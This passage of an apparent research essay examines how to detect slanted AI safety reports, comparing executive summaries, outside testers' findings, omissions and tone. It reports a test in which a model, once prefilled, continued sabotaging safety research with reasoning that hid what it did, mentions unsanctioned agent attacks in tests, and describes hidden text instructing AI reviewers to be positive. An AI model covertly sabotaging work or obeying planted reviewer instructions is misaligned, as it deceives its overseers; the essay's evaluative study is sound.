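Anthropic's executive summary rates Mythos 5 as "broadly comparable" to the other two models on attacks of this kind. It cites the coding and computer tests, where Mythos 5 ranked between them, and highlights a record low attack rate on an outside benchmark. It omits web browsing, where attacks succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8. The detailed section reports this result and adds that updated safeguards, which Anthropic was planning to deploy, reduced the rate to zero on the same test.

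That may not be slant. The summary of a card with more than 300 pages has to leave out nearly everything, and Anthropic could argue that a problem with a working fix didn't belong there. The comparison is also easy to abuse. Anyone who reads every table and then picks the most embarrassing row will find something in any card, and the browsing row stands out here partly for that reason. A reviewer should decide which results a fair summary must mention before reading the summary, and apply the same rule to every developer.

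Some gaps between a summary and its report are mistakes. The executive summary of the June card originally described alignment risk as "low", while the body described it as "very low". The summary was therefore more negative than the body for about two weeks, until Anthropic corrected it on 25 June.

Developers choose which results go in the tables, so a summary can match its tables perfectly and still be too positive if the developer left out the worst test.

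### The developer against an outside tester

When an outsider runs a test and the developer describes the result, the reviewer has two accounts of the same finding, and any difference between them can't come from the model. Simula, the Norwegian institute that reviewed the June card, found what it considers a clear case of reassuring presentation. In its summary, it writes that AISI found Mythos 5 to be "about seven times more likely" than older models to compromise safety research, and that Anthropic reported this quietly "beneath a reassuring headline".

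The figure comes from a test in which the model works as an AI research assistant. AISI first gave it ordinary safety research tasks, and it never sabotaged them. AISI then wrote the first part of the model's record itself, a technique called prefilling, including steps in which the model appeared to have already begun sabotaging the research, and checked whether it would carry on. Mythos 5 actively continued 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When Mythos 5 continued the sabotage and the prefilled record included reasoning, its reasoning didn't match its output in 69% of cases, which AISI counts as covert behaviour. The figure was 68% for Mythos Preview, 15% for Opus 4.7 and zero for Opus 4.8.

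The card prints AISI's conclusions at length. Four accounts of the result are now in circulation, two of them Anthropic's.

| Account | Size of the change | Condition | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, as printed in the card | 14%, against 2% and 1% | Only after prefilling; none unprompted | "Noteworthy", with uncertain implications |
| Anthropic's list of key findings | "More readily" | Prefilled content | Not "fully novel or actively dangerous" |
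| Anthropic's executive summary | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Alignment "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" |
| Simula's summary | "About seven times" | Not mentioned | Presented better than the evidence shows |

Simula has a point. The entry in the key findings opens by calling Mythos 5 "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefilling, which is weak wording for a result that includes a sevenfold rise. The entry gives no figure, and the executive summary doesn't mention the finding at all.

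But Simula's summary leaves out the prefilling. Someone who read only that summary would conclude that Mythos 5 sabotages safety research of its own accord, though AISI found no case of this. Simula also describes compromising safety research as working against tests of the model's own behaviour, whereas AISI tested whether the model would sabotage research it had been asked to help with. Anthropic plainly reports another of Simula's examples, the weaker handling of conversations about self-harm, in its executive summary. An outside review can be slanted too, so it is safer to compare the developer's wording with the tester's own text than with a paraphrase of it.

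Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to the review in public, but the card contains something like an answer in advance. Before publication, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many internal discussions and asked it whether the draft alignment section was fair. The model judged that it was, and that the section presented AISI's findings in full. That judgment is right about the section as a whole but doesn't cover the short versions at the front. Anthropic also did a small tone audit of the model's review, which it thought had a "slightly warmer or more positive tone" than the model's list of concerns merited.

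Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and calls the problem "a frontier-wide pattern". A likely example is OpenAI's statement that the model is on par with its predecessor, which follows a table in which GPT-5.5 scores 0.925 for handling extremist content and all three comparison models score 1.000. The score for hateful content was lower too, but OpenAI traced this to requests for translation that its policies allow. If every developer plays down regressions in this way, comparing each developer's report with what its own outside testers wrote can still reveal the bias, although measuring abnormal tone can't.

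Even two honest accounts will normally differ somewhat in tone. AISI was looking for problems in one area, while Anthropic had to weigh the result against hundreds of others. AISI may also have had reasons to be gentle, since it relied on special access from Anthropic and developed some of its methods with the company. And it tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5, so the two accounts might describe slightly different models.

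### The system card against the launch post and the 10-K

A developer writes about the same model for different readers, often on the same day. Comparing these documents shows how the developer's language changes with the audience and the legal risk.

*Mixed Messages* (Tabatabaei, 2025) compared the tone of earnings press releases with that of the conference calls held to discuss the same results. When the two differed, share prices tended to drift down over about two months, and profitability and revenue growth weakened later. Company insiders also sold more shares in the following week. Tabatabaei concludes that managers mix their messages on purpose to confuse investors. The insider sales are consistent with this explanation, but managers who were merely unsure of their company's prospects might also sound inconsistent and sell shares.

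Anthropic's September release would be a good place to try this. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) opens by calling the two models "the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work" and soon turns to price. In the card published with it, Anthropic rates alignment risk less favourably than it did in the June card. Scoring both documents whole would mainly show that one is about products and the other about risks. Differences in subject matter also explained part of the gap in Tabatabaei's sample. It would be better to compare the safety section of the post with the safety summary of the card, and to check whether the post mentions the changed rating.

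The 10-K is a less promising comparison. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning AI among their risk factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, though many of the passages were generic. In a sample of 495 sentences about AI that the study examined closely, 42% came from the ten largest listed technology companies. That is about 21 sentences per company on average, which is too little text for a reliable tone score. Anthropic has not yet filed a 10-K.

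Risk factors in a 10-K are also gloomy by design, so their contrast with a confident system card doesn't show that the card is biased. If a future Anthropic filing warned that determined attackers might defeat its safeguards, it would sound gloomier than the June card, which calls breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", but the two statements would be consistent. A contradiction about a fact, such as whether an incident took place, would be much stronger evidence than any difference in tone.

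### A report against its predecessor

Most companies write this year's 10-K by editing last year's. "Lazy Prices" (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) is the finance study to follow for comparing a report with the previous one. It measured how much companies changed the wording of their annual and quarterly reports between 1995 and 2014. Companies that changed more had lower share returns afterwards. Buying shares in companies that had changed little and betting against those that had changed a lot would have earned up to 1.88% a month. Since copying is easy, managers mostly rewrite a passage when something has happened, more often bad than good. Investors were slow to notice the changes, so share prices reflected them late.

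*When Managers Change Their Tone, Analysts and Investors Change Their Tune* (Druz, Petzev and colleagues, 2020) measured changes in tone rather than wording. It compared the share of negative words in 100,000 earnings calls from 2003 to 2016 with the share in each company's previous call, controlling for changes in the tone of the press release and the analysts' questions. An increase in negativity strongly predicted lower earnings, while a decrease only weakly predicted higher earnings. The researchers had expected this, because managers prefer to sound positive and need a good reason not to. If the same is true of AI developers, a safety report that is more negative than the developer's last one deserves attention, but readers can infer little from a more positive one.

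The closest work on AI developers so far is *Silent Revision* (2026), which measures undisclosed changes in their safety frameworks. Safety reports also suit comparison with earlier ones, because developers reuse so much text that a changed sentence stands out.

Anthropic's alignment rating went from "very low" in June to "low" in September. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. "Lazy Prices" is about this kind of informative change. But a researcher who had saved the 11 June version of the card would have missed the change, because its executive summary still said "low" by mistake.

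A simple measure of similarity would also treat a harmless synonym as a bigger change than a worse rating. One measure in "Lazy Prices" divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Alignment risk is very low" and "alignment risk is low" share four words out of five, so they are 80% similar. "Alignment risk is very low" and "alignment risk is very slight" share four out of six, so they are 67% similar.

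Whether a result looks like an improvement also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Without safeguards, coding attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time, which is much better than Opus 4.8 (7.03%) but worse than Mythos Preview (0.0%). Anthropic gives both comparisons, but a developer that wanted to look good could give only the favorable one. A researcher who always used the most recent card would also get a different answer from one who used the card for the most similar model.

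### The published summary against blind ones

The last comparison is a proposal, and nobody seems to have tried it on safety reports. Several people who haven't seen the published text would write their own summaries from the report's tables, and the reviewer would compare the developer's summary with theirs.

1. Take the result tables, the descriptions of the tests and the margins of error. Remove the developer's comments and the names of the company and its models.
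2. Give them to writers who know the field, with the same word limit and intended reader as the published summary.
3. Have other people label the sentences in all the summaries as good news, bad news or neither, without knowing which summary is the developer's.
4. Rank the summaries from most to least positive.

If the developer wrote its summary the same way the blind writers wrote theirs, it would have a 1/(k + 1) chance of being the most positive when compared with k blind summaries. With nine blind summaries, that chance is one in ten. Reducing it to 5% takes 19, which is a lot of work for one report.

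Pooling reports takes less work. Suppose the published summary is more positive than the middle blind summary in 15 of 20 reports. If published summaries were generally no more positive than blind ones, a result at least that lopsided would happen only about 2% of the time. This figure assumes that the reports are independent, so they should come from as many developers as possible. Twenty reports could therefore reveal a common slant, whereas the regression method would need thousands. Unlike abnormal tone, this measure could also detect exaggeration across the whole industry.

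Tabatabaei used a similar benchmark in finance, having a language model write a press release from the transcript of each earnings call. These releases matched the tone of the calls much better than the managers' own releases did, which Tabatabaei takes as evidence that the inconsistency between managers' releases and calls isn't random. But the model worked from the managers' words and could have copied their tone. To avoid this problem in safety reports, blind writers should get the tables without any of the developer's prose.

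Language models would be the cheapest blind writers, and a reviewer could easily use them to produce 19 summaries. But they may write more warmly than people do, as Anthropic noticed with Mythos Preview's review. If they do, a slanted summary would look ordinary beside theirs. Comparing their summaries with a few written by people from the same tables would show how large this bias is.

Blind writers can also misjudge a result that the developer describes correctly. They would have treated GPT-5.5's lower score for hateful content as bad news, because only OpenAI's investigation showed that the cause was translation requests that were allowed. A gap between the two summaries is a reason to ask the developer for information that isn't in the tables, which will sometimes justify its summary.

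### What could count as later bad news

Each of the five comparisons can show a gap between a text and what it is compared with. To learn whether such gaps are a sign of misleading reports, researchers need to know which reports later turned out to be misleading. Finance researchers used restatements and lawsuits to identify them. Four other kinds of evidence could serve this purpose for safety reports.

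Corrections are the easiest to find, at least where the developer lists them. On 8 April 2026, a day after publishing its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had actually come from Opus 4.6 and corrected its account of an outside group's findings. On 25 June, it admitted that the Fable 5 card had described a change in grading that hadn't yet applied to the published scores. None of these corrections shows that a card was too positive, and the change from "low" to "very low" made one card more positive. Much of the 11 June list records a change to the product rather than a correction of the report. Anthropic had planned a safeguard that would interfere with some AI research without telling the user, and Willison notes that it withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers. Somebody would therefore have to judge whether each correction made the card more or less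 positive, and how much it mattered. A plain count would also make developers that list their corrections look worse than those that edit their cards silently.

Incidents are closer to what researchers want to compare tone with. The best documented example is the set of incidents that led Anthropic to raise its alignment rating, because Anthropic conceded that its earlier judgement had been too confident. AISI has also published an incident report about unsanctioned agent behaviour during a routine hacking test. But the number of known incidents depends on how many people use a model and how closely anyone monitors it, so a developer with good monitoring will find more.

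Outside tests can contradict a report directly. The clearest case is METR's judgment in its November review that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold for automated research. More often, outside tests produce new bad results without contradicting the report. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. That result counts against OpenAI's card only if the card gave a different impression and AISI tested the same version of the model, which is hard to establish when a card doesn't identify the version tested. Outsiders mostly test models from developers that cooperate with them, so the least open developers could end up with the fewest bad results.

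Findings by regulators would carry the most weight, but no regulator appears to have found a safety report misleading. The laws under which regulators might make such findings are new, and the Federal Trade Commission's investigation is still open. The closest case is the export directive of June 2026, which led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user, but it concerned national security rather than the accuracy of the card.

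Whichever outcome researchers choose, there will be few cases. If 6 of 60 reports turned out to be misleading, those six would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations more positive than the rest on average for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Huang and colleagues had 460 restatements and still found only a weak link with tone.

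## Omission, ordering and writing for the measure

A developer can slant a safety report without making any sentence sound too positive, by leaving out the worst test, putting the good results first, or avoiding words it knows a scoring program counts. Tone scores are bad at detecting all of these. Some other methods do better, but they usually take far more work.

### Tests that a report leaves out

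Suppose a developer runs six safety tests, its model does badly on one, and it publishes only the other five results in flat, accurate prose. The report will have the same tone as an honest report on a model that passed every test. Comparing the report's tone with its fundamentals won't reveal the omission either, because the expected tone would be based on the five published results.

A reviewer needs a list of what the report should contain in order to notice a missing test. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) made a 100-point list, with 45 points for critical risks and safety evaluations, and applied it to the public documentation of 50 models at a total cost of less than $3. For each item, a program searched the web, three language models separately labelled what it found as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label counted.

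The largest losses were on three safety items, each worth four points per model, or 200 points across the 50 models.

| Item | Points lost | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive behaviour | 148 | 74% |
| Hallucinations (confident false answers) | 124 | 62% |
| Child safety | 116 | 58% |

Some of these gaps may have innocent explanations. The 50 models included vision models, and a test for deception makes little sense for a program that only labels images.

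*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, but the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added new companies, so the fall doesn't measure a change in behaviour alone. Most companies published results of risk tests, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This omission is serious because a model can score well on questions it has already seen without being any more capable.

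The choice of list matters a great deal, as the scores for Elon Musk's company xAI show. Mamirov and colleagues, who gave credit for any detailed public text on a topic, put it among the best, at about 80%. Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score. They looked for much more specific facts, such as the five largest sources of each kind of training data, the amount of computing power used in training and the five biggest business customers. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded the companies' conduct and gave xAI an F. They noted that it had published no data on whether its models could automate AI research. A reviewer who chose the list after reading the report could make almost any developer look open or secretive.

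Finance researchers measure omission on earnings calls by classifying each executive's reply to an analyst's question as an answer or a non-answer. When the reply is a non-answer, the question shows what the company chose not to discuss. System cards don't include questions from outsiders, but the Future of Life Institute sent a survey to the nine companies it graded, and five replied. Those five also had the highest overall scores, averaging 1.83 on a scale that runs to 4.3, while the other four averaged 0.58. Part of this gap exists because replying counts towards the score and gives the graders more evidence. It would be better to send every developer the same written questions after each release and record the share that got a direct answer.

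The developer's previous report is another possible list. If a test in that report is missing from the new one, the omission needs an explanation. There may be a good one, as when OpenAI retired tests that had become too easy. Companies also drop other disclosures. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Programs that look for omissions can report gaps that don't exist and miss real ones. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documentation they examined, including 97 for information about usage, so a program that searches for one heading will report gaps where the information appears under another. Keyword searches can miss real gaps. Chae and colleagues found a keyword about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256 of the 500 model cards they examined, but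 one keyword was enough for a card to count, and a vague disclaimer can contain one.

### Good news first

A report can include every result and still put the bad ones where few people will read them. Cheng, Roulstone and Van Buskirk (2018), in *Are Investors Influenced by the Order of Information in Earnings Press Releases?*, studied 62,545 quarterly releases from 2005 to 2012. They scored each sentence with the Loughran-McDonald lists and divided each release into equal parts. The average tone was +0.33% in the first third, +0.04% in the second and −0.67% in the last. (Many releases end with legal warnings, which probably account for some of the drop.)

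Cheng and colleagues then measured "emphasized tone", the tone of the first fifth of a release minus the tone of the whole. They found it was no higher at companies that later restated their accounts, that had a history of only just meeting forecasts, or whose releases had high abnormal tone, where it should have been higher if managers were using order to mislead. Emphasized tone followed performance, averaging 0.62 percentage points at profitable companies and −0.08 at those reporting a loss, so companies with bad results didn't generally open with whatever good news they had.

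Cheng and colleagues conclude that managers mostly begin with what matters most, as journalists do. Share prices support this. Companies whose releases had higher emphasized tone had higher returns over the three days around the announcement, and their share prices then kept moving in the same direction. If the order had fooled investors, prices should have fallen back. The question isn't settled, because an earlier study, which Cheng and colleagues cite, concluded that managers put good figures in headlines strategically and that investors overreact.

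A positive opening is therefore weak evidence of slant in a safety report too, but it is easy to measure and tells a reviewer where to look. The financial recipe needs one change. The first fifth of a 200-page system card is 40 pages long and may cover a single topic, such as cyberattacks, so a reviewer should leave the executive summary aside and work section by section:

1. Remove tables and headings, and compute the good-news-minus-bad-news score for the whole section and for its first fifth.
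2. Subtract the whole-section score from the first-fifth score.
3. Put the section's sentences in random order many times, and see how often chance produces a gap at least as large.

Suppose a section has 50 sentences, of which 18 are good news and 16 are bad. Its score is (18 − 16) / 50 = 0.04. Of the first ten sentences, six are good news and two are bad, so they score 0.40, which is 0.36 higher than the whole section. Shuffling the sentences at random would still produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because neighbouring sentences tend to be about the same result. Shuffling whole paragraphs instead would account for this, and averaging over all the sections in a card would give a more reliable answer.

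Order may also reveal more about a writer's current choices than overall tone does. In Cheng and colleagues' sample, the correlation between one quarter's release and the next was 0.87 for length and 0.76 for overall tone, but only 0.50 for emphasized tone. Companies seem to reuse a template but decide each quarter what to put at the top.

### Companies that write for the program

Loughran and McDonald were right to worry that managers would avoid the words on a list. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether companies changed their language once they knew programs were reading it.

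To identify which companies expected machine readers, the researchers first measured how often programs, rather than people, downloaded each company's annual and quarterly reports from the SEC's website. According to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary of an earlier version of the research, automated downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and from 39% to 78% of all downloads.

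The researchers then compared disclosures from before and after the Loughran-McDonald lists were published in 2011. They looked separately at negative words on those lists and at similar words that only the older Harvard dictionary counts as negative. A company having a bad year should use more of both, while one trying to score well with a program would avoid only the words on the Loughran-McDonald lists.

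After 2011, companies with many automated readers cut back on the finance list's negative words, relative to the Harvard list's. When the automated share of a company's downloads was one standard deviation higher, the finance list's negative words made up 0.1 percentage points less of the text, or about 7% of the negative words in an average 10-K. The Harvard words showed no such relation. The published version adds a second turning point, the 2018 release of BERT, the model on which FinBERT is built. The effect was stronger at companies that needed outside finance and at those at lower risk from lawsuits.

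The press releases that Huang and colleagues studied all predate the finance list, so no manager could have written them with it in mind. Managers can now do so, and the same test on today's releases might find less, which makes the older findings harder to reuse.

Nobody has yet published a standard word list for safety reports. Once somebody does, developers could adapt quickly, because only a few of them write most of the reports and their staff follow this kind of research. To detect this, reviewers could borrow the design that Cao and colleagues used, publishing one list and keeping a second list of near-synonyms private. If words on the public list became rarer while those on the private list didn't, developers would probably be choosing words to improve their scores.

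Replacing the word list with a language model doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. To avoid the listed words, a company has to learn them, but with a language model it can submit a draft, ask for a score, and revise until the score improves. Developers have access to the same models as their reviewers, and some of them built the models. Anthropic has already asked Mythos Preview whether a draft section was fair. That was a sensible check, but a developer could use the same procedure to revise a slanted draft until no model flagged it.

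In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that some researchers had tried a cruder trick. They hid instructions in their papers, in white or tiny text, telling AI reviewers to be positive. A developer would be foolish to try this in a system card, because anyone can extract the hidden text. Carefully chosen wording is much harder to detect, and nobody appears to have tested whether developers already choose their words with language models in mind.

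### Reports that a language model drafts

Tone is evidence about an author only if the author chose the words. Research cited by Mamirov and colleagues has shown that language models can write model cards automatically. Readers usually can't tell how much of a safety report a model drafted or edited.

If a company's drafting model adds three positive words per thousand, it raises the tone by 0.3 percentage points, which is 0.44 standard deviations of abnormal tone in Huang and colleagues' sample. If every developer used that model, the regression's constant would absorb the increase. If only one did, its reports would look suspiciously optimistic, even though nobody there meant to mislead anyone. Their tone would also seem to change whenever the company switched drafting models.

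AI drafting can also remove evidence. Larcker and Zakolyukina's models relied on how individual executives talked, such as how often they said "you know" or "fantastic". A language model would remove most of these habits. An executive who wanted to hide a bad result could have the model describe it in the same tone as everything else.

A report drafted by a model may still be slanted, and the developer is still responsible for it. But the evidence of intent is now in the staff's instructions to the model and their edits to its draft, which outsiders normally don't see. "Summarize these results" and "summarize these results so that customers aren't alarmed" might produce fairly similar text, but only the second instruction is evidence of a motive.

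### Tracing each claim to its evidence

A reviewer can skip tone and check what supports each claim. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues did this for OpenAI's 60-page GPT-5 system card in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*. Two annotators marked every claim, defined as any statement about what the system can or can't do, or about a threat that OpenAI had reduced. They then worked out which requirement each claim was meant to satisfy, such as "GPT-5 shall be fair". A third expert helped them settle disagreements.

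They found 74 claims and 22 requirements. OpenAI had not written the requirements down, so the annotators had to infer them. The support was very uneven:

- Twenty-nine of the claims concerned a single requirement, that the model should have little or no ability to help with chemical or biological weapons.
- Fairness rested on one claim, which gave the model's results on one benchmark. The card didn't define fairness.
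- Nothing in the card supported the requirement about emotional dependency and psychological distress with evidence. OpenAI only described research it meant to do.

A tone score would have missed the last gap, because a promise of further research sounds responsible. The subject was hardly minor. In the same month that OpenAI published the card, a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a 16-year-old to take his own life. (He had used an earlier model.)

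Khuu and colleagues also drew a diagram for the weapons requirement, linking each conclusion to a strategy and each strategy to its evidence. The diagram showed a difference that the card had obscured by covering biological and chemical risk in one section. The case on biological weapons relied on safeguards and three further lines of testing, while the case on chemical weapons relied on safeguards and a single threshold assessment. If the safeguards failed, the chemical case would have much less evidence left than the biological one.

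Nine of the 22 requirements compare GPT-5 with earlier models. For example, it must hallucinate less often than they did. A model could meet all nine and still be unsafe if its predecessors were bad enough.

The annotators had to use their judgement to interpret several terms that the card left undefined, and Khuu and colleagues report no agreement statistic, so another team might find a different number of claims. They also studied only one card closely. Tracing a claim shows whether it has evidence behind it but doesn't test how good that evidence is.

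### Standards for reporting a test

Reporting standards deal with part of that problem by specifying what a developer must disclose about each test. STREAM, published in 2025, does this for tests of chemical and biological capabilities in model reports. *Evaluation Cards* is a broader system that collects published results for thousands of models and flags missing information. It checks whether anyone could repeat a test, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the result, and whether different sources agree.

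Its first survey of the field covered more than 100,000 results, 96.5% of which lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where both developers and outsiders had reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers supplied none.

Most combinations of model and benchmark (98.2%) had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups of results that could be compared across organizations, the results differed by more than 5%. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for the number of questions in a test.

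Only 0.8% of safety benchmarks had results from developers alone, compared with 15.1% of benchmarks for multi-step tasks. But these are mostly public benchmarks, and a system card also relies on the developer's private tests, which outsiders can't run.

Standards catch some vague claims that are neutral in tone. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" reports a very high score in neutral language, but the original source shows that the score is for MATH-500, one particular set of problems within the MATH family. A reader who didn't know that might compare it with another model's score on a different set.

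### Audit with access to the records

A developer can mislead readers even if it satisfies a disclosure index, supports every claim and reports all the settings. Suppose its model refuses 90% of harmful requests on average. In a test with 100 requests, chance alone will move the score by about three points either way. If the developer runs the test three times and publishes only the best result, it can expect to report about 92.5%, or about 94.6% if it runs the test ten times. Because the published score and settings are accurate, readers would need a record of the other runs to detect the problem.

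This is the strongest argument for giving auditors access to internal records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to interview staff and see model internals, training processes, governance records and how the company allocates its computing power. They also say auditors should be able to choose their own measures rather than only confirm the company's. An auditor with that access could look for unpublished runs, compare early drafts with the final report, and ask who moved a bad result to the appendix. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises.

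Current practice falls well short of this. Brundage and colleagues say that no one now exceeds the lowest of their four levels of assurance, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Most outside assessments still use public information. When a developer does grant more access, it is usually under a private contract, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. An auditor who sees only the runs that the developer hands over is in much the same position as the public. The auditors that six companies have agreed to hire by the end of December may face this problem.

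### Where tone analysis is cheaper

Tone analysis is cheaper than manual analysis and can cover more cards. Khuu and colleagues needed about ten hours of meetings to agree on the claims in one 60-page card, or some 30 hours of work across three people, not counting the reading. At that rate, the meetings for 80 such cards would take 2,400 hours of work, more than a year for one person, and many recent cards are several times longer. A program can score all 80 in an afternoon for a few dollars at most.

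Anyone can also run tone analysis on a launch post, a chief executive's essay or a system card from 2023 without the developer's permission, whereas an auditor can examine only the companies that cooperate. Old documents are especially useful because nobody could have written them to suit a measure that didn't exist yet. Tone analysis can also reveal when a developer reports a bad result in full but describes it too kindly, which a disclosure index can't.

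A reviewer with 500 hours could score all 80 reports for tone and trace the claims in 16 of them. It would be better to pick perhaps ten of the 16 because they sound most positive for their results, and the other six at random from the rest. Reports slanted by omission may sound ordinary, so picking all 16 by tone would miss them. If the claims in the random six turned out to be about as badly supported as those in the other ten, the tone score wouldn't be worth the time it takes.
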